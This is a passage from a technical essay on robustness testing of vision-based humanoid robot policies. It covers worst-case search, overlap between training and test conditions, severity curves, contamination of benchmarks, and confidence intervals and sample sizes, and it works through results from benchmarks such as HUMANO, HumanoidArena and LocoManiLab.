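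Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) run into this problem in *Z-sight* when they interpret SIMPLE's levels. Their policy, which predicts future camera features alongside its actions, outperformed three others at every level. They attribute the other policies' sharp losses at Level 2 to randomised target positions. But Level 2 also changes the robot's position and keeps all the visual changes from the levels below. Comparing Level 2 with Level 1 supports a narrower conclusion, that something about the new layout hurt performance in scenes that already looked unfamiliar. Separating the effects of the robot's position and the target's would take two further tests.

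*Being-M0.7* labels the same levels easy, medium and hard and adds up the successes across them. The total is a fair way to rank policies on the whole benchmark, but two policies with opposite weaknesses can have the same total. The results also don't always match the labels. In SIMPLE's handover task, the policy Ψ0 succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at each of Levels 0 and 1 and in all 10 at Level 2. Ten attempts are too few to show that Level 2 was easier, but these results don't support calling it hard.

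Testing every combination of shifts would settle these questions, but it would take many more episodes. Each condition in HUMANO takes 2,500 episodes, so testing one policy on the baseline and seven separate shifts takes 20,000. Testing all 128 combinations of the seven shifts would take 320,000. Adding only the 21 possible pairs to the baseline and separate shifts would take another 52,500.

A smaller plan is to test each change separately and then run one more test with all of them together. In HUMANO this would add 2,500 episodes. If the combined loss is much larger than expected from the separate losses, the tester can investigate the most plausible pairs, such as lighting and object position. As with low baselines, the extra loss may not show if the success rate is already near zero. SIMPLE's software has separate components for distractors, materials, lighting and positions, so testers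 should be able to run the missing single-factor tests there without building a new benchmark.

### Searching for the worst case

All the tests so far use a fixed list of changes and choose the details of each change at random, so their average results can hide a small set of conditions in which the policy nearly always fails.

HumanoidArena's visual test shows how easily this can happen. The light tilts by a random amount between −20 and +20 degrees about each of two axes. Imagine a policy that loses sight of the ball only when both tilts exceed +16 degrees, perhaps because a shadow then falls across it. That corner makes up a tenth of the range in each direction, or 1% of all possible tilts. The chance that 60 random episodes never land in it is

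$$0.99^{60} \approx 0.55.$$

More than half of such tests would miss the problem. If one episode did encounter it, the success rate would fall by less than two points, too little to notice. Testing more policies would not help, because each policy gets the same 60 random seeds and therefore the same 60 lighting conditions.

A search uses the results of earlier episodes to choose the next condition. The tester first sets limits on what may change, such as the range of light angles and object positions. Call the set of allowed conditions $C$, and let $J(\pi, g; c)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ with tracker $g$ succeeds under one exact condition $c$. The search looks for

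$$c^* = \arg\min_{c \in C} J(\pi, g; c),$$

the condition in which success is least likely. It tries some conditions, keeps the ones that went worst, tries others close to them, and repeats. A plain record of success or failure gives the search little to go on, because two successes look the same even if one was a narrow escape. Searches therefore work better with a graded score, such as how far the ball stopped from the net or how far the torso tilted.

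A search can also vary a disturbance during an episode. HUMANO keeps its lighting, blur and camera angle fixed throughout each episode, so its tests cannot reveal weaknesses that depend on when a disturbance occurs. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi and colleagues (2024) searched for sequences of disturbances that would make learned controllers for four-legged robots fail. They found that small disturbances in the right order could cause failures in controllers that had seemed robust.

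Searching on a physical robot is slow, and each attempt may end in a fall. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar et al., 2025) reduces the number of physical attempts by editing recorded camera images to show new conditions, such as different lighting, and estimating the policy's success from how unusual the edited images are for the policy. This can help a tester decide which conditions to try on the robot. It is better suited to changes in appearance than to changes such as a slippery floor, because editing an image doesn't reproduce the loss of grip.

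A worst case shows that a policy can fail, but not much about how often it will. The corner in the lighting example might never occur in a real building, or it might occur every afternoon when the sun reaches a particular window. The result also depends on the limits the tester chose. If those limits allow a ball behind a wall, the search will find that case, and the failure will reveal nothing about the policy. Checks like HUMANO's rejection of impossible starting positions are even more important here, because a search for failures tends to find any simulator flaw that causes them.

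Chance can also make the worst condition found by a search look worse than it is. When the search runs only a few episodes in each of hundreds of conditions, the policy will do badly in some through bad luck alone, and the search selects those. The tester should rerun the worst condition with fresh random seeds and report only the new result.

Fixed lists are still better for comparing policies, because every policy faces the same conditions. A search finds different conditions for each policy, and a longer search will usually find conditions under which the policy does worse. The two methods work well in sequence. If a search finds that a low light from the left makes the robot miss the ball, the tester can add that light to the fixed list and test every policy under it.

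## Setting how far test conditions lie from training conditions

After choosing an axis, the tester has to set its range, such as how far out the ball may lie or how much the camera may turn. This range determines how much of the test is new to the policy. HumanoidArena's football test is meant to use new ball positions, but most of them are probably not new.

### How much of a wider range is new

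In their baseline test, Wang, Xie and colleagues started the ball between −1.2 and +1.2 metres on each of two axes, the same range as in training. They widened both ranges to ±1.45 metres for the perturbed test. Flow Matching with the tracker TWIST2 scored in 53.3% of baseline episodes and 41.7% of perturbed ones.

The wider square contains the original one. If the simulator draws positions uniformly, the share of perturbed episodes in which the ball still lands in the original square is the ratio of the two areas:

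$$f = \frac{2.4^2}{2.9^2} = \frac{5.76}{8.41} \approx 0.685.$$

About 41 of the 60 perturbed episodes would then start from positions in the training range, and only about 19 from outside it. The measured success rate is a weighted average of the rates in the two regions:

$$J_{\text{wide}} = f\,J_{\text{in}} + (1-f)\,J_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose that success inside the original square stays at 53.3%. Then

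$$J_{\text{out}} = \frac{0.417 - 0.685 \times 0.533}{0.315} \approx 0.16.$$

On that assumption, the policy scored about three times in the 19 episodes with new positions. Its loss in those episodes is 37 percentage points, compared with 12 across all episodes. Dividing the overall drop by the share of episodes with new positions gives the same answer more quickly: 11.7 / 0.315 ≈ 37.

The estimate is fragile. If the simulator places the ball near the centre more often than near the edges, even fewer episodes use new positions. Success inside the original square may also have changed by chance, because the two tests place the ball at different points. Dividing by 0.315 also magnifies the noise and the loss equally. One extra goal in the perturbed test would raise the measured success rate by 1.7 points and the estimate for new positions by 5.3 points.

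Among the other football results, ACT with SONIC rose from 16.7% to 23.3%. The same calculation implies that it scored 38% of the time from new positions, more than twice its rate from familiar ones, which is hard to believe. Flow Matching with TWIST2 had the largest drop of the eight combinations of policy and tracker. Average football success across all eight was 29.8% at baseline and 29.6% in the perturbed test. The 37-point figure therefore shows how overlap can hide a loss, but it is weak evidence that this particular policy has one.

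The new positions may also be too close to the old ones to cause much trouble. The band between the two squares is only 25 centimetres wide. Suppose the 100 demonstrations have ball positions scattered at random over the training square, which gives a density of $\rho = 100/5.76 \approx 17.4$ per square metre. Away from the edges, the median distance from a test position to the nearest demonstrated one is

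$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{\pi \rho}} \approx 0.11 \text{ metres}.$$

The same reasoning gives a distance of about 0.25 metres for a ball halfway across the new band, with demonstrations on only one side. That is roughly double the previous distance, but the robot needs at most a short extra step.

The overlap between training and test conditions also varies between tasks. In OpenDoor, the door's range along one direction grows from 1.30 to 1.56 metres. If nothing else changes, 84% of the door positions are still within the training range, and only about ten of the 60 episodes test new positions. In a task with $n$ independent coordinates, widening every range by the same factor as in football leaves a share $(1.2/1.45)^n$ of episodes entirely inside the training range. That share is 68.5% for one object on a plane ($n=2$) and 47% for two ($n=4$). The same widening therefore makes a harder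 test in DoubleDesk, where both the hammer and the basket move, than in football.

### Sampling only new conditions

Fixing this takes almost no extra work. The tester draws positions from the wider square, discards any that fall inside the original one, and continues until 60 remain. Every perturbed episode then starts from a new position, so the success rate matches its label.

Testers can sometimes correct existing results too. HumanoidArena's episode seeds are reproducible, so a tester who has the log of outcomes can regenerate the ball positions without running a policy and sort the episodes by whether the position was familiar or new. Across the eight combinations of policy and tracker, this would give roughly 150 football episodes from new positions without simulating any more episodes.

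*HUMANO* avoids most of the overlap with training conditions by setting a minimum change as well as a maximum. It turns the camera by 10 to 20 degrees on each of two axes. If it drew angles uniformly from ±20 degrees, a quarter of the episodes would turn the camera by less than 10 degrees on both axes. *HUMANO* also describes a single split of rooms for the whole benchmark, with 30 rooms reserved for testing. All variants of a floor plan stay on the same side of the split, so a room that tests one task cannot appear in the training data of another.

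A test with a minimum turn of 10 degrees cannot show whether a turn of 3 degrees already does harm, and small misalignments are likely to be more common than large ones on a working robot. To find where the harm begins, the tester needs to try several levels of the same change.

### Severity curves

A severity curve plots the success rate against the size of one change. Let $s$ be that size, with $s = 0$ for the baseline, and let $J(s)$ be the success rate when everything else stays the same. The curve shows whether a policy gets worse gradually or works up to some point and then fails. One convenient summary is the severity $s_{1/2}$ at which success has fallen to half its baseline value:

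$$J(s_{1/2}) = \tfrac{1}{2}J(0).$$

*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) includes a gap-jumping task in which gap length is a natural variable for such a curve. A simulated humanoid with 56 controllable joints runs forward and jumps over gaps in the floor. As in the 2026 benchmarks, the controller has two layers. The upper layer uses camera images to set target positions for the head, hands and feet, and the lower layer, trained on 836 clips of human motion, moves the joints. Because gap length is continuous, a tester can train on one range of lengths and then lengthen the gaps by, say, 10 centimetres at a time.

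Longer gaps are harder because the distance a body covers in the air is roughly its forward speed multiplied by its time in the air. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and stays up for 0.3 seconds covers about 60 centimetres, and a longer gap needs more speed or a higher jump. Past some length no policy can succeed, because the motors are too weak or the lower layer has never learned such a jump. A tester can therefore learn little about the upper layer's vision from results at the longest gaps. A tester should also count the gaps the robot clears, because the reward in this task rises with running speed and so doesn't measure gap clearing alone.

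Among the 2026 benchmarks, HUMANO's blur axis comes closest to having a curve of this kind. It blurs images at one of ten strengths, from 1 to 10 pixels. With 2,500 episodes per policy, an even split would give 250 at each strength. But the published result is one average success rate per policy, which for GR00T N1.7 is 10.3%, against 28.5% at baseline. This average doesn't show whether the policy would still be usable with a slightly dirty lens. A policy that kept its full baseline rate up to 3 pixels of blur and nearly always failed beyond that would average close to 10%, but so would a policy that did equally badly at every strength.

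The nominal strength of a blur also differs from the strength that reaches the network. The software blurs an image 640 pixels wide, and if a policy then shrinks it to 256 pixels, a 1-pixel blur becomes 0.4 pixels, which barely changes the image.

### LocoManiLab's Low, Mid and High levels

LocoManiLab tests all twelve of its policies with the SONIC tracker at three levels of visual perturbation. Wang, Han and colleagues separate atomic tasks, which need one skill, such as opening a fridge, from compositional tasks, which chain two to four skills. Each success rate below is a percentage from 50 tasks, with 20 attempts per task. "None" is the baseline on the same tasks.

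| Policy | Atomic, none | Low | Mid | High | Compositional, none | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM0.5 | 90.1 | 89.3 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 58.5 | 42.5 |
| XR-1 | 85.2 | 90.0 | 85.4 | 70.5 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| π0.5 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 51.0 | 44.1 | 40.7 | 34.1 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 75.3 | 59.8 | 54.1 | 47.6 | 41.6 | 20.7 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 70.7 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 61.6 | 36.7 | 31.2 | 27.2 | 22.1 |
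| SmolVLA | 73.9 | 68.5 | 66.9 | 58.0 | 17.4 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| Ψ0 | 55.1 | 48.3 | 43.4 | 38.4 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Fast-WAM | 52.8 | 36.7 | 28.8 | 28.0 | 28.6 | 19.4 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| StarVLA-α | 47.6 | 41.2 | 32.7 | 25.4 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| PRTS | 37.0 | 30.9 | 36.3 | 32.3 | 34.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| X-VLA | 54.5 | 39.4 | 32.7 | 27.9 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Diffusion Policy | 27.6 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

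The best policy depends on the level. XR-1, from Xiaomi's robotics team, leads at Low on both kinds of task, with 90.0% on atomic tasks and 71.1% on the other kind, against 89.3% and 60.8% for DM0.5, from the Dexmal team. DM0.5 leads on both at Mid, with 86.9% and 58.5% against 85.4% and 57.7%, and at High, with 83.0% and 42.5% against 70.5% and 39.5%. The two leads at Mid are small enough to be chance, but the 12.5-point lead on atomic tasks at High is not. Someone who tested only at Low would have picked XR-1 without seeing how much its scores drop under stronger changes.

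PRTS shows the opposite problem, because the first step is already too large. Its success rate on compositional tasks falls from 34.3% to 4.1% at Low, so it can fall little further at the other two levels. Finding where the policy breaks down would require a milder level. On atomic tasks, its success rate hardly changes, and is higher at Mid than at Low.

These rows can't be read as severity curves, because Low, Mid and High aren't points on a measured scale. Low replaces half of the eligible textures, and Mid and High both replace 70%. All three levels vary the colour and intensity of the light by the same amount. Camera changes begin at Mid and are small, up to 1 centimetre and about 3 degrees. High also zooms the image by up to 12% and adds distracting objects, but the software could fit them into only 38 of the 100 tasks, so the other 62 are tested without them.

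The averages reflect these uneven steps. Across the twelve policies, average success on atomic tasks falls by about 6 points from none to Low, 3 from Low to Mid, and 6 from Mid to High, and the drops on compositional tasks are nearly the same. The smaller drop from Low to Mid may simply mean that Mid adds less change than the other two levels do. A graph with the levels equally spaced would hide this difference and make the policies appear nearly stable from Low to Mid, then much less so from Mid to High.

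Perturbation at the "Low" level does not always make a test harder. XR-1 scored 90.0% on atomic tasks at Low and 85.2% with no perturbation. This may be because half of the perturbed episodes have an extra spotlight, which could make some objects easier to see.

The lack of a common scale also makes benchmarks harder to compare. GR00T N1.7 lost under 5 points on atomic tasks between LocoManiLab's Low and Mid levels, where the camera starts to move. Under HUMANO's camera shift, it fell from 28.5% to 11.0%. A simple explanation is that HUMANO turns the camera by at least 10 degrees on both axes, while LocoManiLab turns it by about 3 degrees at most. Readers can see such differences when benchmarks report shifts in degrees, centimetres and pixels rather than with labels such as "camera, medium".

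### New to which training data?

So far, "new" has meant absent from the demonstrations. If the training data change, the same test can become easier or no longer count as a perturbed test.

*HUMANO*'s pretraining experiment changes the training data and keeps the tests fixed. After further pretraining on 5,000 demonstrations from all eight suites, GR00T N1.7 succeeded far more often than the standard model on the Basic suite at baseline, as reported above. The pretraining also raised average success under the seven shifts from 15.7% to 41.4%.

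The table breaks the result down by axis. Retention is the success rate under a shift divided by the baseline success rate.

| Condition | Basic suite only (%) | Retention | All suites first (%) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21.6 | – | 54.4 | – |
| Distractor | 17.2 | 0.80 | 35.6 | 0.65 |
| Lighting | 16.0 | 0.74 | 48.8 | 0.90 |
| Background | 24.8 | 1.15 | 62.4 | 1.15 |
| Camera viewpoint | 8.8 | 0.41 | 15.2 | 0.28 |
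| Language | 22.0 | 1.02 | 54.4 | 1.00 |
| Sensor noise | 9.2 | 0.43 | 29.6 | 0.54 |
| Robot initial state | 12.0 | 0.56 | 43.6 | 0.80 |
| Average of the shifts | 15.7 | 0.73 | 41.4 | 0.76 |

Success under shift more than doubled, but average retention rose only from 0.73 to 0.76, and the absolute drop grew from 5.9 to 13.0 points. The 41.4% success rate under shift matters most for deciding whether to use the robot. However, the averages are weak evidence that the model became less sensitive to change, because most of the gain under shift came from the model getting better at the tasks in general.

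Retention changed much more on individual axes than on average. It rose from 0.56 to 0.80 when the robot started from a different place, and fell from 0.41 to 0.28 when the camera turned. The content of the added demonstrations may explain this. The Spatial suite starts the robot on different sides of an object, and the Movement suite makes it walk up to things before using them, so a policy trained on both has already seen varied starting positions and may cope better with a shift of 10 to 15 centimetres. None of the eight suites is designed to vary the camera angle. Each success rate comes from 250 episodes, so this explanation still needs testing, but it fits the idea that extra data help most with the changes they contain.

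Training length is a confound in this experiment, because the pretrained model had about 80,000 training steps in total and the standard model had 20,000. However, the pretrained model had less practice on the Basic suite, going through those demonstrations about 15 times, compared with 73 times for the standard model. Pretraining on data from SIMPLE instead gave 16.4% at baseline and 9.5% under shift, a retention of 0.58. That comparison cannot separate the effect of more varied data from that of more data, because the SIMPLE set had only about 1,300 demonstrations and a different command format.

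### Pretraining data that the tester cannot inspect

VLA models bring a further difficulty because another team has often pretrained them on data that outsiders cannot search. XR-1's developers used over 100,000 hours of real-world robot recordings, while LocoManiLab's simulated demonstrations total 51.5 hours. A lamp colour or table surface that never occurs in LocoManiLab's demonstrations may well occur many times in XR-1's recordings.

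In *HUMANO*'s tests under changed lighting, GR00T N1.7 kept 87% of its baseline success and π0.5 kept 84%, while ACT kept only 22%. *HUMANO* froze the vision-language network in both VLA models and trained only the parts that produce actions, so how they process a scene under a coloured lamp depends on earlier training. That training may have taught them something general about light, or it may have included similar lamps. Part of GR00T N1.7's result may also come from the random colour changes that *HUMANO* applied to the model's training images.

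Whether the pretraining data included a test condition matters for a claim that the policy generalises to lighting it has never seen, but hardly matters to someone who wants a robot that works in a dim kitchen. Unless testers can inspect the pretraining data, they should describe the condition only as "absent from the demonstrations". A tester who needs a stronger claim can create new textures or objects after the pretrained weights are released. Those exact items cannot have been in the pretraining data, although similar ones may have been. The tester can also train the same network from random weights as a control, but with only a few thousand demonstrations, that control may fail even at the baseline.

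### Randomisation during training

Domain randomisation can deliberately bring a perturbed condition into the training conditions. If the training images cover lamps of every colour in some range, a test with a lamp from that range is a baseline test, even if it is labelled as perturbed in the benchmark.

Wei and colleagues tried a version of this in SIMPLE. They fine-tuned the policy Ψ0 on a task in which the robot bends down and hands over an object. When all the demonstrations came from Level 0, the policy succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts at Level 0, 8 of 10 at Level 1 and 5 of 10 at Level 2. When half came from Level 1, which adds new materials and lighting, it succeeded in 8, 7 and 8 attempts, respectively. They conclude that policies need varied images in training to handle harder environments.

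That conclusion is reasonable, but these numbers give it little support. Success rose only at Level 2, whose distinctive change is new starting positions, and the added demonstrations did not vary those. At Level 1, which the new training data did cover, success went from 8 to 7. With ten attempts per result, a difference of three successes can easily be luck. In a different experiment in the same study, on another task, raising the number of human-operated demonstrations from 10 to 100 had a larger effect, increasing success at Level 2 from 3 of 10 to 9 of 10. The density of demonstrations within a range may matter as much as the range's width.

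Image augmentation, a milder form of randomisation, alters the recorded images during training. It differs between policies and is easy to overlook. In LocoManiLab, XR-1's training varied only brightness, contrast and saturation, while training for DM0.5 and π0.5 also cropped the images at random and rotated them by a few degrees. A crop enlarged to full size looks much like the zoom in the High preset, and a small rotation looks somewhat like a tilted camera. Part of the High preset was therefore less new to DM0.5 and π0.5 than to XR-1. On atomic tasks, DM0.5 and π0.5 kept 92% and 93% of their baseline success, while XR-1 kept 83%.

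Augmentation cannot be the whole explanation, because InternVLA-A1.5 was trained without any and kept 87%, while GR00T N1.7 was trained with crops and colour changes and kept 73%. Separating the network's effect from that of its training images would require retraining XR-1 with DM0.5's augmentation and repeating the High test.

HumanoidArena has the same imbalance on a smaller scale. Its training settings list image transforms for π0.5 but only resizing and padding for the other three policies. If those transforms alter brightness or colour, the lighting test is closer to π0.5's training conditions than to those of the other policies. Listing each policy's augmentation next to its score in the results table would let readers judge this.

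### Perturbed demonstrations as training data

Publishing a perturbed test also makes it easier to train for. *HUMANO* released 30,000 perturbed demonstrations along with the 5,000 ordinary ones, covering every shift but the robot's initial state, or six of the seven. For the visual shifts, *HUMANO* replayed the original recordings and rendered them with the change applied, so a demonstration with a turned camera pairs the turned view with the correct original motion. If a policy reaches for the wrong place when the camera turns, these demonstrations supply the training examples it lacks.

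The standard protocol forbids training on these demonstrations, which the team offers for adaptation and robustness studies. This rule works for people who knowingly enter the benchmark, but it is less effective when a laboratory pretrains a general model on every public humanoid dataset and someone else later tests that model on HUMANO. The scores would then look like evidence of robustness to new conditions, even though the training data had included those conditions.

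Contamination varies in degree. A model might have trained on the same kind of change with different values, such as camera turns of 5 degrees, on the same range of values, or on the same rooms and layouts that the test uses. The background axis is the most exposed to the last of these because its shift is defined by the 30 reserved rooms. If a released demonstration was recorded in one of those rooms, that room no longer counts as unfamiliar.

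The team released no demonstrations for changes in the robot's starting place, so this shift can serve as a rough check. If a later model improves greatly on the six shifts with released demonstrations but not on this one, training on the perturbed demonstrations would be one likely explanation, though better vision could produce the same pattern. Testing slightly beyond the published range, for example with camera turns of 20 to 25 degrees, is a more direct check. A model that has learned to account for the camera's direction should get worse gradually, while a sharp fall just past 20 degrees would suggest that it had learned only the published range.

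Anyone with the simulator can make more perturbed demonstrations, so withholding the existing ones would not solve the problem. HumanoidArena specifies its perturbations in configuration files, and SIMPLE's software can render recorded motions under new lighting and materials. Benchmark designers can instead keep some rooms, textures and random seeds private and replace them from time to time. Developers can state which public datasets they used to train a model.

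Test results can also influence a model trained without perturbed demonstrations, if its developers use those results to choose which saved version to publish. In *HUMANO*'s pretraining experiment, baseline success ranged from 48.4% to 57.2% across versions saved during the final stage of training. Choosing the highest-scoring version would have raised the reported 54.4% by almost three percentage points. Wang, Han and colleagues avoid this in LocoManiLab's main comparison by fixing the length of training in advance and testing only the final version.

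## Counting trials and measuring the loss

A perturbed test produces two success counts, one at baseline and one under the changed condition. Diffusion Policy with SONIC, for example, scored 27 goals in 60 baseline football episodes and 18 in 60 under a directional lamp. That is a loss of a third, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. The tester has to decide how to express a loss and how many episodes are needed to distinguish a loss from chance.

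### Drop, retention and fall rate

Write $J_0$ for the baseline success rate and $J_1$ for the success rate under the changed condition. The absolute drop $D$ and the retention $R$ are

$$D = J_0 - J_1, \qquad R = \frac{J_1}{J_0}.$$

The absolute drop in success rate and the fraction of the original rate retained can rank policies in opposite orders. Under HumanoidArena's changed lighting, ACT with TWIST2 fell from 15% to zero on DoubleDesk, while Diffusion Policy with SONIC fell from 75% to 55% on the box task. ACT had the smaller drop (15 percentage points against 20), but it retained none of its original success rate, while Diffusion Policy retained 73%.

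Both measures can also make a bad policy look good. A policy whose success rate falls from 15% to 14% has a drop of one point and a retention of 0.93, but it still fails 86% of the time under the changed condition. A policy that falls from 80% to 60% scores worse on both measures but is far more useful. Any report of drop or retention should therefore include the success rate under the changed condition, $J_1$.

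When the baseline is very low, a single episode can decide the retention. On DoubleDesk, π0.5 with TWIST2 succeeded once at baseline, once under changed lighting (a retention of 1) and never with retextured walls (a retention of 0). This lack of room to fall is called a floor effect. With 60 episodes per condition, a policy with a baseline below 10% cannot show a significant loss at the usual 5% threshold, even if it fails every perturbed episode. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, a split as uneven as five successes against none has a 5.7% probability if the perturbation has no effect, while six against none has a 2.7% probability.

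The fall rate is the number of episodes with a fall, $f$, divided by the number of episodes, $n$:

$$F = \frac{f}{n}.$$

The fall rate adds information because, as Wang, Han and colleagues point out, policies with similar success rates can differ in stability and effort. As at baseline, though, it means little without the success rate. Under changed lighting, π0.5 with TWIST2 fell in 7 of 420 episodes, half its baseline count, but its successes also dropped from 137 to 110, so the robot may have attempted less. The lower fall rate could also be due to chance, since the difference is 1.7 percentage points with a margin of about 2.1 points either way.

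### The margin on sixty episodes

Wang, Xie and colleagues run each combination of policy, tracker, task and condition with three random seeds and 20 episodes per seed. If the episodes are independent and the true success rate is $p$, the measured rate varies from one set of $n$ episodes to another with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

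$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 0.127.$$

A measured 50% is therefore compatible with true rates from about 37% to 63%.

A drop has a wider margin than either rate alone, because both are uncertain:

$$D \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{J_0(1-J_0)}{n_0} + \frac{J_1(1-J_1)}{n_1}}.$$

On the three object tasks together, ACT with TWIST2 fell from 51 successes in 180 episodes (28.33%) to 26 (14.44%) under changed lighting. The drop is 13.9 points with a margin of 8.3, so the interval runs from about 6 to 22 points. Performance almost certainly fell, but the loss could be mild or severe. Diffusion Policy with TWIST2 fell from 64 successes (35.56%) to 58 (32.22%) on the same tasks when the objects were spread more widely. That interval runs from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 13. The result is compatible with no change, but also with a loss about as large as the one estimated for ACT, so it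 doesn't show that the policy is robust.

Retention needs a different calculation because it is a ratio. With $k_0$ and $k_1$ successes, an approximate 95% interval for its logarithm is

$$\ln R \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-J_0}{k_0} + \frac{1-J_1}{k_1}}.$$

ACT's estimated retention is 0.51, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.78. The formula for the interval divides by the success counts, so the interval becomes very wide when either count is small.

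The simple margin also breaks down near zero. For one success in 60 it gives a range from −1.6% to 4.9%, and a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this by shifting the centre towards 50%. With $\hat p$ for the measured rate and $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With this interval, one success in 60 gives a range of 0.3% to 8.9%, and no successes gives zero to 6.0%. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), a study of robot arms with noisy depth cameras, reports the interval beside every count. For example, it lists four successes in 30 as 13.3%, with a range of 5.3% to 29.7%.

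### What the published ± figures mean

The figure after the ± sign in HumanoidArena's results is a standard deviation, not a margin of this kind. For a single task, it measures how much results varied across the three groups of 20 episodes.

Diffusion Policy with TWIST2 has a baseline of "50.0 ± 0.0" on the box task. The zero means that each of the three groups of 20 trials had ten successes, but the true rate is still uncertain by 13 points either way. At a true rate of 50%, three such groups have the same number of successes about 2% of the time. Of the 224 single-task entries in the full results, five have a success rate above zero and a spread of zero, about the number expected by chance.

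For an average over several tasks, the ± figure combines chance with differences in difficulty. ACT's 28.33% average on the object tasks has a published spread of 13.94 points. About 70% of that variance arises because the box task is easier than DoubleDesk, and running more episodes would not reduce it. The margin on the average, calculated from the 180 episodes, is about 6.6 points. The published figure is too large to serve as a margin here and too small on the box task, so it is better to calculate margins from the counts.

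None of these margins accounts for variation between training runs, because each policy was trained once and the three seeds vary only the test episodes.

### Comparing the same episode twice

HumanoidArena's episode seeds don't depend on the test condition, so the seventh football episode under the new lamp should start with the ball in the same place as in the seventh baseline episode. A tester can then compare the episodes pair by pair.

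Let $b$ be the number of starts where the policy succeeds at baseline and fails under the change, and $c$ the number where the reverse happens. With $n$ pairs, the drop and its standard error are

$$D = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Pairs with the same outcome in both trials don't affect the difference, so McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose outcome changed. It checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain.

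In the football example, the difference of nine goals could have arisen in several ways. If nine starts went from success to failure and none went the other way, the chance of a result this lopsided without a real effect is 0.4%. If 20 went from success to failure and 11 went the other way, the chance is 15%. Both cases give the same published totals, 27 and 18, so distinguishing them requires the episode log. Diffusion Policy's randomness doesn't invalidate the test, because it flips outcomes in both directions equally often. Pairing helps less in the wider-placement test, where the ball has moved.

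Averages can hide many changes in individual outcomes. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, tested six robot-arm policies under six kinds of change, first separately and then all at once, from the same 400 starting situations. For each start, they compared whether a policy survived every separate change with whether it survived the combination. In one case, the two results differed for 29.0% of the starts, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled, so the averages showed no detectable difference.

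Physical robots can't repeat a start exactly, but they can come close. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends overlaying a reference photograph on the camera image to put objects back in place. One shirt-folding policy in the paper succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starts reproduced this way. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it succeeded in none of eight attempts from the same starts. If the policy's success rate had not changed, the chance of that result would be about 1 in 500, so eight attempts were enough to expose an unplanned perturbation.

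### How many episodes a test needs

Small losses take far more episodes. For an unpaired test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from $p_0$ to $p_1$ (its power), each condition needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}$$

episodes. A drop from 50% to 40% requires about 390 per condition. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a similar figure of 356 for telling 60% from 70%.

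With 60 episodes per condition, the test would detect that ten-point drop only about one time in five, and when it did, it would exaggerate the drop. From a baseline near 50%, a measured drop must be at least 18 points to be significant, so the test detects a true drop of ten points only when chance makes it look nearly twice as large.

The table applies these formulas to the benchmarks' trial counts, for a baseline of 50%. All figures after the counts are in percentage points.

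| Episodes per condition | Example | Margin on one rate | Drop detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | SIMPLE, one task at one level | ±31 | about 50 |
| 20 | LocoManiLab, one task | ±22 | about 40 |
| 60 | HumanoidArena, one task | ±13 | about 25 |
| 420 | HumanoidArena, all seven tasks | ±5 | about 10 |
| 1,000 | LocoManiLab, 50 tasks | ±3 | about 6 |
| 2,500 | HUMANO, 100 tasks | ±2 | about 4 |

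Benchmarks with many tasks give a precise average score but imprecise scores for individual tasks. HUMANO, for example, runs 25 episodes per task, so each task's score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

Pairing reduces the number of episodes needed if most starts have the same outcome in both conditions. When a share $\psi$ of the pairs changes outcome, detecting a drop of $D$ takes roughly $7.84\,\psi/D^2$ pairs. A ten-point drop with 20% of pairs changing needs about 155 pairs instead of 390 episodes per condition. For five-point differences, *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) gives a requirement of 600 to 1,500 pairs, which by this formula corresponds to 19% to 48% of pairs changing.

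Tests on physical robots rarely come near such numbers. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on VLA models and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. He names one exception outside those 13, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which used 50 to 200 trials per condition and hid from the evaluators which policy was running.

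*HABIT* (2026), a dataset for robots that work around people, follows the usual practice of reporting results without error bars, with 20 trials per condition. It argues that a fixed set of representative situations reduces variation and that more physical trials are impractical. Covering the situations evenly does reduce variation, but it doesn't remove the policy's own randomness, and calculating error bars from 20 trials requires no further trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, is more cautious about its 10 episodes per task. It reports averages over all tasks, treats results for single tasks as coarse indicators, and recommends at least 100 episodes for claims about one task.

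More episodes don't help if they all repeat the same change. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, notes that the relevant sample size for a claim about unseen objects is the number of objects. For example, sixty episodes with HumanoidArena's retextured door measure fairly well how a policy performs on that door, but they sample only one new door texture.

### 168 comparisons and an unlikely improvement

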